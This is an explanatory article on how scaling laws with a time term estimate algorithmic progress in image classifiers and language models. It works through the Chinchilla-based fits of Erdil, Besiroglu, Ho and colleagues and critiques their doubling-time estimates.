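# Scaling laws with a time term: estimating how fast language-model algorithms improve

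## How a scaling law can measure algorithmic progress

A scaling law for language models is an equation that estimates how well a model will predict text, given the resources used to train it. The two most important resources are the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training data, which researchers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Since 2022, researchers have also used scaling laws to estimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which better architectures, optimisers and training recipes reduce the resources needed for a given result. They do this by adding each model's publication date to the equation. They usually express the answer as a doubling time, which is how long better algorithms alone take to improve results as much as doubling the computation would.

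Newer language models make smaller prediction errors than older ones, but they also have more parameters and more training data, so a smaller error does not by itself show a better algorithm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, plotted 231 language models by date and training computation. The models grew larger and more accurate at the same time, so the plot alone does not show how much of the gain came from scale.

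One way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold performance fixed and count the computation needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in neural networks, and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP) each one needed. The count fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. The paper also introduced the idea of effective compute. The effective compute of 2018 systems is the computation developers would have needed to reach 2018 results by scaling up 2012 methods. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold, multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called this estimate more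 speculative than the rest of their work.

Retraining old systems also has weaknesses. The result depends on the exact target. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A bigger obstacle is that matching a recent language model with the methods of 2012 might take more computation than anyone can buy. Hernandez and Brown suggested using scaling laws to estimate how much computation such a run would need without actually training the model.

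### Loss and the Chinchilla law

Loss, technically called cross-entropy, is a language model's average prediction error per token. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the error there is −ln p, measured in nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Cutting the loss by 0.1 lowers perplexity by a little under 10%.

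The usual starting point is an equation from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. It carries the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model or dataset, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The third is the penalty for finite training, which takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The scaling exponents α and β set how quickly each penalty shrinks. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4,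 B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters reduces the parameter penalty by about a fifth and does not change the data penalty.

Training compute, C, is about 6·N·D floating-point operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the approximation.

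Comparing Chinchilla with its predecessor, Gopher, shows why N and D need separate terms. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with about the same compute. The fitted equation gives Gopher a parameter penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. This predicted gain comes entirely from splitting the same compute budget differently between parameters and data. Measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a standard test text drawn from Wikipedia, also fell, from 7.75 to 7.16, although Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla may have seen more of the test text because it had four times the training data.

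The constants are less certain than the form of the equation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-analyzed a partial reconstruction of the original data, got substantially different estimates, and found that the published ones fit the reconstructed data poorly. The time-dependent fits use the same form but estimate the constants anew.

### Adding time

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended the Chinchilla law with an approach that Erdil and Besiroglu had tried on image classifiers two years earlier. The preprint appeared in March 2024, and a revised version with different numbers but the same derivation appeared at the NeurIPS conference that December.

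Let t be the number of years, fractions included, between some reference date and a model's publication. Suppose that better algorithms make each parameter count for more as time passes, at a constant growth rate g_N, and each token count for more at a rate g_D. Then a model has effective parameters and effective data of

N_eff = N·exp(g_N·t) and D_eff = D·exp(g_D·t)

These are the amounts a developer would have needed at the reference date to reach the same loss. If g_N is 0.2, a model published five years after that date has 2.7 times as many effective parameters as actual ones. Now put the effective quantities into the Chinchilla law in place of the actual ones. Raising N_eff to the power α multiplies the growth rate by α, so the law becomes

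L = E + (A/N^α)·exp(−α·g_N·t) + (B/D^β)·exp(−β·g_D·t)

This is the augmented scaling law. With the inputs held fixed, the parameter penalty shrinks at a yearly rate α·g_N and the data penalty at a yearly rate β·g_D. Ho and colleagues write these products as α_year and β_year; they are the year coefficients, and they are what the fit actually estimates. To get back to a growth rate one has to divide:

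g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β

The estimated rate of progress is the year coefficient divided by the exponent, so an error in the exponent changes the estimate even when the year coefficient is right. For example, a year coefficient of 0.06 means that effective parameters grow at 0.2 a year if the exponent is 0.30, and at 0.4 a year if the exponent is 0.15.

The substitution assumes that efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate and that it multiplies the inputs of every model by the same factor, whatever the model's size. The year coefficients capture anything that changed over time and lowered loss for a given N and D, including cleaner training text. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their equation cannot separate the effect of cleaner text from that of algorithms that make better use of the same text.

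### From growth rates to a doubling time

Effective parameters double when exp(g_N·t) = 2, and effective data double when exp(g_D·t) = 2, so the two doubling times are

T_N = ln 2/g_N and T_D = ln 2/g_D

Effective compute follows from the shortcut C ≈ 6·N·D, with effective quantities in place of actual ones: C_eff = 6·N_eff·D_eff = C·exp((g_N + g_D)·t). The growth rates add, and

T_C = ln 2/(g_N + g_D)

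or, in the form that Ho and colleagues use, 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

The product N_eff·D_eff is a useful guide to loss when developers split their compute budgets well between model size and training data. Otherwise, two models with the same product can have quite different losses, as Gopher and Chinchilla did.

Take a developer with a compute budget C who may divide it freely between parameters and data. In year t the developer wants the N and D that minimise E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β, subject to 6·N·D = C. Multiply both sides of the constraint by exp((g_N + g_D)·t), and it reads 6·N_eff·D_eff = C_eff. This is the problem a developer faced at the reference date, with the same constants and a larger budget. The best reachable loss must therefore equal the best loss that a budget of C_eff would have bought at the reference date:

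L_best = E + K·(C_eff/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

where K is a constant made up of A, B and the exponents. Only the product N_eff·D_eff matters, and a year of progress is worth exactly as much as multiplying compute by exp(g_N + g_D). The best split itself may drift. If all the progress is in the use of data, the best model for a fixed budget gets larger each year and trains on fewer tokens.

To use invented round numbers, if a fit gives α = 0.30, β = 0.25, α_year = 0.06 and β_year = 0.10, then g_N = 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 and g_D = 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, which makes T_N about 3.5 years and T_D about 1.7 years. The rates sum to 0.6, so T_C = 0.693/0.6 = 1.16 years, or 13.9 months. The yearly factor is exp(0.6) = 1.82, which is also 2^(12/T_C) with T_C in months. By the same conversion, the doubling time of roughly eight months that Ho and colleagues report for language models is a factor of about 2.8 a year.

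We can also use the example to check the claim about loss. Suppose E is 1.7 and a model has a parameter penalty of 0.5 and a data penalty of 0.6, so its loss is 2.8. One year later, with N and D unchanged, the penalties have shrunk to 0.471 and 0.543, and the loss is 2.714. A developer with 1.82 times the compute at the reference date, split optimally between N and D, would reach the same loss.

### When developers do not split the budget optimally

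That agreement depended on the numbers chosen. At the optimal split, one per cent more parameters and one per cent more data lower the loss by the same amount. If P is the parameter penalty and Q is the data penalty, this means α·P = β·Q. In the example, both sides are 0.15.

Away from the optimum, the compute value of a year's progress depends on how the developer would have spent extra compute. Suppose a share s of any proportional increase in compute goes to parameters and the rest to data. Progress lowers the loss at a rate α·P·g_N + β·Q·g_D, and extra compute lowers it at a rate s·α·P + (1−s)·β·Q for each unit of growth, so the growth in compute that would match a year's progress is

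(α·P·g_N + β·Q·g_D) / (s·α·P + (1−s)·β·Q)

This reduces to g_N + g_D for every value of s if and only if α·P = β·Q. With the same invented coefficients, a model short of data could have a parameter penalty of 0.2 and a data penalty of 0.9, which still gives a loss of 2.8. The doubling time is then about 12 months if extra compute is split equally between parameters and data, 18 months if it all goes to data, where it lowers the loss most, and 5 months if it all goes to parameters. The formula ln 2/(g_N + g_D) gives 13.9 months in all three cases.

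The imbalance in this example is realistic. By the published Chinchilla constants, one per cent more data would have lowered Gopher's loss about four times as much as one per cent more parameters, and the ratio in the example is slightly under four. Other models lie much further from the optimum, on both sides. The rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues is about 20 training tokens per parameter; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 at 1.7 and the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, at about 1,875. The Llama 3 ratio is deliberately high. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that developers train small models on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The formula 6·N·D does not include the cost of running the model.

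Ho and colleagues noted in their preprint that the closed formula does not check that compute is split optimally, so they also computed the doubling time a second way. They calculated how much a doubling of optimally split compute would reduce the loss, then how long algorithmic progress would take to produce the same reduction. The median was 8.6 months, compared with 8.4 from the formula. This close agreement supports the arithmetic, but it is expected from the algebra because the second method imposes the optimal split. It does not show what the doubling time means for models that were far from optimal.

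Finding a better split between N and D could count as algorithmic progress, but the augmented law mostly leaves it out of the doubling time, because N and D enter separately and a better balance shows up as a change in inputs. The omitted gain is not trivial, since the preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that switching from the earlier scaling rules to Chinchilla's was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 to 4, depending on scale, though the NeurIPS version lowered this to between 1.25 and 1.6.

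### Estimating the coefficients

Researchers infer the growth rates by fitting the equation to published models whose loss, size, dataset and date are known. A residual is the gap between a model's reported loss and the loss the equation predicts. The researchers choose the constants that minimise the average squared residual, sometimes plus an extra term.

That extra term is regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that pulls them towards zero unless the data clearly support them. It makes estimates from a small, noisy dataset more stable but also adds some bias.

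Cross-validation tests an equation on data not used to fit it. In leave-one-out cross-validation, researchers drop one model, fit the equation to the others, predict the dropped model's loss, and repeat this for every model. The average squared prediction error is the cross-validation error, which helps researchers choose among versions of the equation, called specifications.

Researchers use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the doubling time. They draw many new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, refit the equation to each, and use the spread of the resulting doubling times as the range.

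None of these tools removes the basic difficulty of separating algorithmic progress from growth in model size. Suppose that parameters had grown at a constant rate k, so that every model published in year t had N = N_0·exp(k·t). The parameter penalty would then be proportional to exp(−(α·k + α_year)·t), and the data would determine only the sum α·k + α_year. A large α with no algorithmic progress would fit as well as a small α with rapid progress. Real models deviate from this trend, and the estimate depends on those that do, such as a small model from a late year or an unusually large one from an early year. Ho and colleagues list the historical overlap between scaling and algorithmic improvement among the limitations of their estimates.

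## The first fit, on image classifiers

Researchers fitted a scaling law with a time term to image classifiers before they fitted one to language models. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that had long been the standard test of image recognition. They estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months.

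Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues fitted an earlier, simpler model in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They regressed the ImageNet error rate on computing power, which explained 43% of the variance. As a robustness check, they added a time trend, which explained another 12%. The trend implied that three years of algorithmic improvement was worth a tenfold increase in computing power, or a doubling about every 11 months. They doubted that the trend applied equally at the cutting edge, and suggested that finding better algorithms might itself take more computing power.

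### The dataset and the equation

Erdil and Besiroglu extended Thompson and colleagues' dataset to cover 124 classifiers from the decade to 2022. They took at most three of the best models from each paper. They left out re-implementations of older models, because they found the reported accuracies unreliable, and networks designed by automated search, because these probably scale differently. Most papers did not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the network's architecture, dataset size and number of passes through the data, or from the training time and hardware.

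They predicted top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which a classifier's first guess is right. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line fits it poorly. They therefore measured errors in log-odds, ln(P/(1−P)) for an accuracy P, which stretches the scale near the top. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is as large a change as going from 50% to 68%.

Their equation, with the symbols changed slightly to avoid a clash with those of the Chinchilla law, is

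P = σ(u)·σ(v), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

u = a + α_year·t + α_compute·ln F

v = b + β_year·t + β_data·ln M

Here t is the number of years since 2012, F is training compute and M is the number of training images. F and M are relative to AlexNet's values of 4.7×10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Accuracy is therefore the product of a compute factor and a data factor, and a low value of either limits it. Time enters each factor separately, so the fit can distinguish algorithms that make better use of compute from algorithms that make better use of data.

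When u and v are large, the equation is close to an augmented scaling law:

1 − P ≈ e^(−a)·exp(−α_year·t)/F^α_compute + e^(−b)·exp(−β_year·t)/M^β_data

The scaling law uses the error rate in place of the loss and has no irreducible term, which implies that unlimited compute and data would bring accuracy to 100%. It uses compute instead of the parameter count because Erdil and Besiroglu found that compute fitted better. This is probably because image networks apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a network does.

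The fitted values are a = 0.889, b = 1.783, α_year = 0.159, α_compute = 0.154, β_year = 0.019 and β_data = 0.063. For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero, so the equation predicts an accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%. The actual accuracy was about 63%. Using ten times the compute with 2012 methods would raise the prediction to 66%, while using 2017 methods with AlexNet's compute and data would raise it to 73%. The scaling-law approximation is much rougher at this end of the range, giving AlexNet an error rate of 58% when the exact equation gives 39%.

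### Choosing the fit and its interval

The 124 models were too few to estimate all seven parameters (six coefficients and the size of the noise) reliably. For example, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 all trained on the same number of images, so comparing them gives no information about the value of more data. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to resampled datasets without regularisation, the data coefficients took unrealistic values about 5% of the time.

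They therefore regularised the fit with prior distributions centred on zero. They set the strength of these priors by leave-one-out cross-validation, choosing the settings that gave the held-out accuracies the highest average log-probability. The chosen priors were fairly loose. For the year and input coefficients, the prior variance was 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 0.3, about twice the largest fitted value.

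Standard errors from a single fit were no use because several widely separated solutions fit the data about equally well, so Erdil and Besiroglu ran 100 bootstrap refits instead. Depending on the specification, 2% to 5% of the refits converged to one of the other solutions, and the resulting distributions were lopsided. A hundred refits is also few for a 95% interval, because the two or three most extreme estimates at each end determine its endpoints.

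### Nine months

The doubling time follows from the compute factor alone. A year of progress adds α_year to u, and a doubling of compute adds α_compute·ln 2, so effective compute doubles in ln 2·α_compute/α_year years. The fitted values give 8.1 months, while the bootstrap refits give a mean of 8.95 months and a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The mean is higher because α_year is in the denominator, so refits with a small α_year give very long doubling times.

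Even this interval may be too narrow. Erdil and Besiroglu also reported that effective compute grew 101% a year, with an interval of 25% to 215%. These rates are logarithmic, so 101% means growth by a factor of about 2.7 a year, not a doubling. Converted into doubling times, the interval runs from 4 to 34 months. The two intervals would match if they came from the same refits, and the gap at the slow end is a fair indication of how imprecisely 100 refits estimate that end.

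Progress in the use of data was less certain. The estimate for growth in effective data was 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithmic progress was mostly better use of compute. The evidence for progress in the compute factor is reasonably good, but the interval for data is so wide that the use of data may also have improved a lot. The nine-month figure excludes any such improvement, whereas the doubling time for language models adds the growth of effective parameters to that of effective data.

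Erdil and Besiroglu also used the fit to split the predicted gain in accuracy between pairs of well-known models into shares for algorithms, compute and data. They calculated the shares using Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over the different orders in which the inputs could change.

| Older and newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change in data |
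| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Across all the pairs, algorithms received 25–70% of the credit and compute 30–55%. Ho and colleagues later summarised the share for data as 10–30%, which excludes pairs in which the dataset did not grow. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a short summary published with the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) put the overall split at roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

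Algorithms get a smaller share of the credit in the later comparisons because compute and datasets grew so much between those models. This is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, since the equation assumes a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu considered estimating a separate level of efficiency for each year, but decided that their data, most of it from the later years, could not support that. They warned readers not to take the constant rate as a finding.

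### Why retraining gave a slower rate

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold result corresponds to a halving time of 16 months, which is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Erdil and Besiroglu still offered two explanations for the difference.

The estimated halving time depends partly on the target accuracy. An easy target makes algorithms look less important because older methods can reach it with moderately more compute, whereas they may be unable to reach a target near the current record at all. The estimated halving time falls from 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% to 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%.

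These numbers do not explain the gap very well. Even at AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, the easy end of the range, the halving time is under eight months, about half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. Most of the variation comes from the last step, to a target of 88%. In the fitted equation, having only ImageNet's 1.28 million images would limit accuracy to about 86% with 2012 methods and 88% with 2022 methods, even with unlimited compute. Hernandez and Brown also checked a harder target and found that matching ResNet-50 took ten times less compute after four years, a halving every 17 months, which is almost the same rate as for AlexNet.

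The other proposed cause was software. Old networks retrained with modern libraries benefit from years of improvements to graphics-chip code, which could make the old algorithms look better than they were. But faster code mostly increases how many operations a chip completes per second. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so most of this benefit would not appear in their count, or in a regression that estimates compute from a network's architecture and number of training passes.

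Differences in what the two methods include seem at least as important. Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks and gave nearly all of them the same optimiser, batch size and maximum number of passes, so their comparison mostly measures the effect of architecture. A regression on published results also includes the effect of other improvements, such as better training recipes. The methods also selected models differently. The 44-fold series follows the most efficient network at each date and ends with EfficientNet-b0, which was partly designed by automated search. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks designed this way and fitted their trend to all the remaining models, efficient or not.

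### What a regression gains and loses

The regression used 124 models that other people had already trained, so it required almost no computation. It could separate compute from data, and it was not tied to one accuracy level. It also measured each network at the scale its designers intended. Hernandez and Brown instead retrained networks only until they matched AlexNet, long before the networks reached the accuracy they were built for. They acknowledged that tuning the networks for this early stage could have increased the measured gains.

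They also thought their method missed the most important kind of progress. When a network reaches an accuracy that no earlier one has reached, there is no old training run to compare it with, and they suspected that such new capabilities accounted for more algorithmic progress than the savings they could observe. A fitted equation can estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed, but only by extrapolating well beyond any model trained with those methods.

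The regression does not control for differences between classifiers in architecture, training recipe, image processing or tuning effort, so the effects of these differences end up in the year coefficients or the noise. These effects can be large. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, the measured efficiency of many networks rose by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. They trained the networks themselves, so they could measure this effect and see where a gain came from, which a trend line through published accuracies cannot show. For example, ShuffleNet v2 matched AlexNet's accuracy with 4.5 times fewer passes through the data and 5.5 times fewer operations per pass. VGG-11 is a more accurate network than AlexNet, but it needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

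Another weakness is that some inputs are estimates. Random errors in the compute figures would weaken the measured relation between compute and accuracy, which tends to lower α_compute. Because later models generally used more compute, the fit would attribute part of compute's effect to the year, raising α_year. Both changes make the doubling time look shorter than it is. The data variable is also crude, because it counts every training image equally, whether or not it resembles the test images.

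Retraining had problems too, because a retrained model does not necessarily match the original. The version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown used reached a top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose right label is among the first five guesses) of 79%, compared with the 83% they listed from the original paper.

### What had to change for text

When Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, turned to language models, they had a simpler outcome variable. Loss has no upper limit like accuracy's 100%, so they no longer needed the log-odds or the product of two factors. They also went back to using parameter count instead of compute.

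Measuring the loss consistently was harder. ImageNet classifiers are all tested on the same images and labels, but language models divide text into tokens in different ways. A model that splits words into many short pieces makes more predictions, and many of them are easy, such as the end of a word given its beginning. Its loss per token can therefore be lower than another model's even if both predict the text equally well. Models also differ in how much preceding text they can use when tested. Ho and colleagues kept only results that reported perplexity per token, and checked separately how much tokenisation and context length affected their estimates.

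No single test had a long enough history either, so they combined results from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older collection. Some texts are more predictable than others, so losses on different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Their main specification therefore gives each benchmark its own constants A and B, but uses the same scaling exponents and year coefficients for all three.

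Finally, the amount of training data varied far more than it had for images. The training portion of Penn Treebank has about a million words, while Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens. A range that wide gives a regression much more information about the value of additional data. But a single exponent then has to describe both a small recurrent network from the early 2010s, trained on one modest collection of text, and a transformer trained on a large part of the web.

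## The main fit on language models

Ho and colleagues fitted the augmented scaling law to language models published between 2012 and 2023. The NeurIPS version of their paper gives a headline doubling time of about eight months, rounded up from a pooled estimate of 7.5 months across several specifications. Their preferred specification alone gives 6.1 months.

### The dataset

They collected over 400 models with a perplexity score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. They took most of the scores from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The fit also required each model's publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. About 231 models had all of these, and few of them date from before 2017.

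Papers often report several versions of one design, and one paper contributed 14 models. Results from the same paper tend to be alike, so counting each as independent evidence would make the estimate look more certain than it is. Ho and colleagues therefore kept at most three models per paper. It is unclear how many models this left. They report removing about 50 models in one place and about 35 in another, yet a later analysis still includes 230 (103 transformers and 127 others, mostly recurrent networks). As a check, they also kept every model and estimated the correlation between residuals from the same paper. It was about 0.45, and the doubling time was 4.5 months.

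When a paper reported ten or more models, the selection favoured those with the lowest perplexity in each category. The dataset therefore reflects published successes more than average practice.

They left out several kinds of model that probably scale differently:

- models that look up stored text while predicting, or that keep a cache of recent text
- compressed or pruned models
- models designed by automated search
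- models that learn from another model's outputs, a method called distillation

Some of these methods get more from less compute, so the doubling time doesn't capture their contribution. It also doesn't capture anything that improves a model after pre-training, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

### Differences between evaluations

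Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. To show how much differences in evaluation matter, the table uses this rate to convert the effects they list into years of progress.

| Difference | Change in perplexity | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a recurrent network from whole words to pieces of words | about 30% lower | 3.4 years |
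| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, with the dataset size fixed | from 8.27 to 5.59 | 3.7 years |
| Undoing formatting quirks in WikiText-103 before testing | about 10% lower | 1 year |
| Moving the test window in longer steps, which leaves some tokens with less preceding text | about 10% higher | −0.9 years |

Ho and colleagues argue that 10% a year is too much for changes in evaluation practice to explain. This is a good argument against gradual drift, but the two largest effects in the table are one-off jumps. Both could have happened when the field moved to large-scale pre-training around 2018 and 2019, and a jump in the middle of the period would steepen the whole trend.

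Their refits are better evidence. Adding a term for vocabulary size changed the doubling time only to 5.5 months, probably because most models tested on the same benchmark split the text in similar ways. They also checked which models had seen the benchmark text. About 85% had trained on a benchmark's training portion but not its test portion, and about 2% on neither. The remaining models, roughly one in eight, had also trained on the test text, which inflates their scores. Refitting the equation to the 85% gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, so this contamination does not seem to explain the result.

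Context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use, is harder to deal with. Ho and colleagues did not control for it. By their rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts could be 10% to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Whether to subtract this depends on what counts as an algorithm, since longer contexts became practical partly through new methods of computing attention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post whose author claims no expertise in the subject, puts these methods in a separate category and calls them probably very important, but does not find a way to quantify them.

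### The preferred specification

The equation that Ho and colleagues chose for their main estimate is

L = exp[a_k − α_year·t − α·ln(N/N_0)] + exp[b_k − β_year·t − β·ln(D/D_0)]

Here k is the benchmark, t is the number of years since the reference date, and N_0 and D_0 are the smallest parameter count and dataset size in the data. Since exp[−α·ln(N/N_0)] equals (N_0/N)^α, the first term is the parameter penalty of the augmented scaling law, written so that it is easier to fit. The second is the data penalty. The constants a_k and b_k take the place of A and B. They start from a value for WikiText-103, with an adjustment for each of the other benchmarks, which makes ten coefficients in all:

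| | Parameter term | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for WikiText-103 | 0.903 | 0.791 |
| Adjustment for Penn Treebank | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Adjustment for WikiText-2 | 0.000 | 0.163 |
| Year coefficient | −0.001 | 0.038 |
| Scaling exponent | 0.083 | 0.030 |

At the reference date, a model with N_0 parameters and D_0 training tokens has a parameter penalty of exp(0.903) = 2.47 and a data penalty of exp(0.791) = 2.21 on WikiText-103. Its predicted loss is 4.67, a perplexity of about 107. Doubling the parameters cuts the parameter penalty by 5.6%, and doubling the data cuts the data penalty by 2.1%. Only the constants differ between the three benchmarks, so these percentages are the same on all of them, and the fit gives a single rate of progress for the whole dataset. This is one reason Ho and colleagues preferred this specification to an alternative with slightly better predictions.

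The separate constants also make the value of more data harder to estimate, because they absorb most of the difference between Penn Treebank and the larger benchmarks. The estimate has to come mainly from comparing models tested on the same benchmark. Many early models trained only on their benchmark's own training text, so those tested on the same benchmark have the same D. The estimate of β therefore depends heavily on later models that trained on much larger collections, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of more data from improvement over time.

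On models left out of the fit, the equation explains about 91% of the variance in loss. Its typical error is still about 0.22 nats, which is two years of progress at 10% a year. The equation can estimate a trend across many models, but the gap between any two of them is weak evidence about algorithms.

#### No irreducible loss

The equation sets the irreducible loss E to zero. The true value for language is not zero, but Ho and colleagues could not estimate it reliably. When they included E in the fit, they got 0.000 for WikiText-103, 0.214 for Penn Treebank and −0.111 for WikiText-2. The last value is impossible, since even a perfect predictor cannot have a loss below zero. The doubling time in that fit was 5.4 months, and the exponents hardly changed. This suggests that setting E to zero has little effect on the measured rate, although the test is weak because the data do not allow a reliable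 estimate of E. Ho and colleagues warn against using their coefficients to decide how to split a compute budget.

#### What D counts

In this fit, D is the number of tokens in the training dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues instead counted every token processed during training, so ten passes through a dataset would make their D ten times as large. Some papers in the data report 100 to 1,000 passes. The formula C ≈ 6·N·D gives training compute only when D counts every token processed, so using dataset size for D greatly underestimates the compute for these models.

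Ho and colleagues also tried defining training data as tokens processed instead of dataset size. Counting all tokens processed gave a median doubling time of 3.0 months, and discounting repeated passes, because a model learns less from each one, gave 3.4 months. Both fits excluded about 100 models whose number of passes was unknown. Assuming a single pass for those models changed the medians to 1.7 and 5.8 months. All four medians are shorter than 6.1 months, but the estimates are noisy, and Ho and colleagues kept dataset size for simplicity.

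### From the coefficients to a doubling time

Dividing each year coefficient by its exponent gives the growth rates:

g_N = −0.001/0.083 = −0.012 and g_D = 0.038/0.030 = 1.267

Effective parameters shrink by about 1% a year, and effective data grow by a factor of exp(1.267), or about 3.5. The rates sum to 1.255, so

T_C = 0.693/1.255 = 0.552 years, or 6.6 months

The published figure of 6.1 months differs from the one calculated from a single set of coefficients because it is the median result of 100 bootstrap refits, each with its own ratios. Rounding does not explain the difference, since coefficients that round to the same three decimals give between 6.4 and 6.9 months.

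### Why the progress lands on data

Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that over a decade language models became far more efficient at using data but no more efficient at using parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu found nearly the opposite for image classifiers, attributing most of the progress to better use of compute. Their equation had different inputs, so the results do not strictly conflict, but the difference is a reason to be careful with either paper's breakdown of progress.

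The language-model data constrain the total yearly drop in loss much more tightly than how that drop is split between the parameter penalty and the data penalty. To tell the penalties apart, the fit needs some models with a large parameter penalty and a small data penalty, and others with the reverse. The fitted exponents are so small that the ratio of the parameter penalty to the data penalty varies little between models. By these exponents, it is only about a third lower for a model with 100 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens than for one with 10 million parameters and a million tokens.

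The bootstrap shows the same difficulty. In 1,000 refits, a higher α_year came with a lower β_year, as if the same total progress were being divided differently between the two terms. The 90% interval for α_year runs from −0.032 to 0.017, so the fit is compatible with either modest progress or a decline in the use of parameters.

The way the fit splits progress between the parameter and data terms affects the estimated doubling time. Doubling the data cuts the data penalty by only 2.1%, so even a small improvement in that term is equivalent to many doublings of data. At the reference date, a year of progress lowers the loss of the smallest WikiText-103 model by about 0.081 nats. If the whole drop came from the parameter term instead, with the exponents unchanged, α_year would be 0.033 and the doubling time about 21 months. This is an illustration, since a new fit would change the exponents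 too.

For the same small model, 21 months is also how often a developer who spent extra compute on parameters alone would have to double that compute to keep up with algorithmic progress. If the extra compute were divided equally between parameters and data, the figure would be about 14 months. By this fit, the model is far from the optimal split, because one per cent more parameters lowers the predicted loss about three times as much as one per cent more data. The ratio is still about three for a model with 10,000 times the parameters, 300,000 times the data and nine more years of progress. The 6.6 months applies to developers who split their compute as the fitted equation recommends, and few if any of the models in the dataset were trained that way.

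#### Better data or better use of data

Even if the progress really belongs to the data term, cleaner text could account for some of it. Suppose that the quality of training text multiplies the value of each token by q(t), and that better algorithms multiply it by u(t). Then

D_eff = D·q(t)·u(t)

The equation contains q and u only as a product. If q grew at 0.6 a year and u at 0.67, the predicted losses would be the same as if q had stayed constant and u had grown at 1.27. Separating the two growth rates would require a measure of text quality, or models from the same year that used the same algorithms on different text.

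The models trained only on WikiText-103's training set all used the same text, so better data cannot explain why the later ones among them did better. But the fit uses a single β_year for both these models and later models whose developers chose their own training text.

Data quality also depends on the benchmark, because training text helps most when it resembles the test text. In the comparison where a better dataset lowered perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, that dataset included Wikipedia, which was also the source of the test text. In the equation, that gain would count as an effect of the year.

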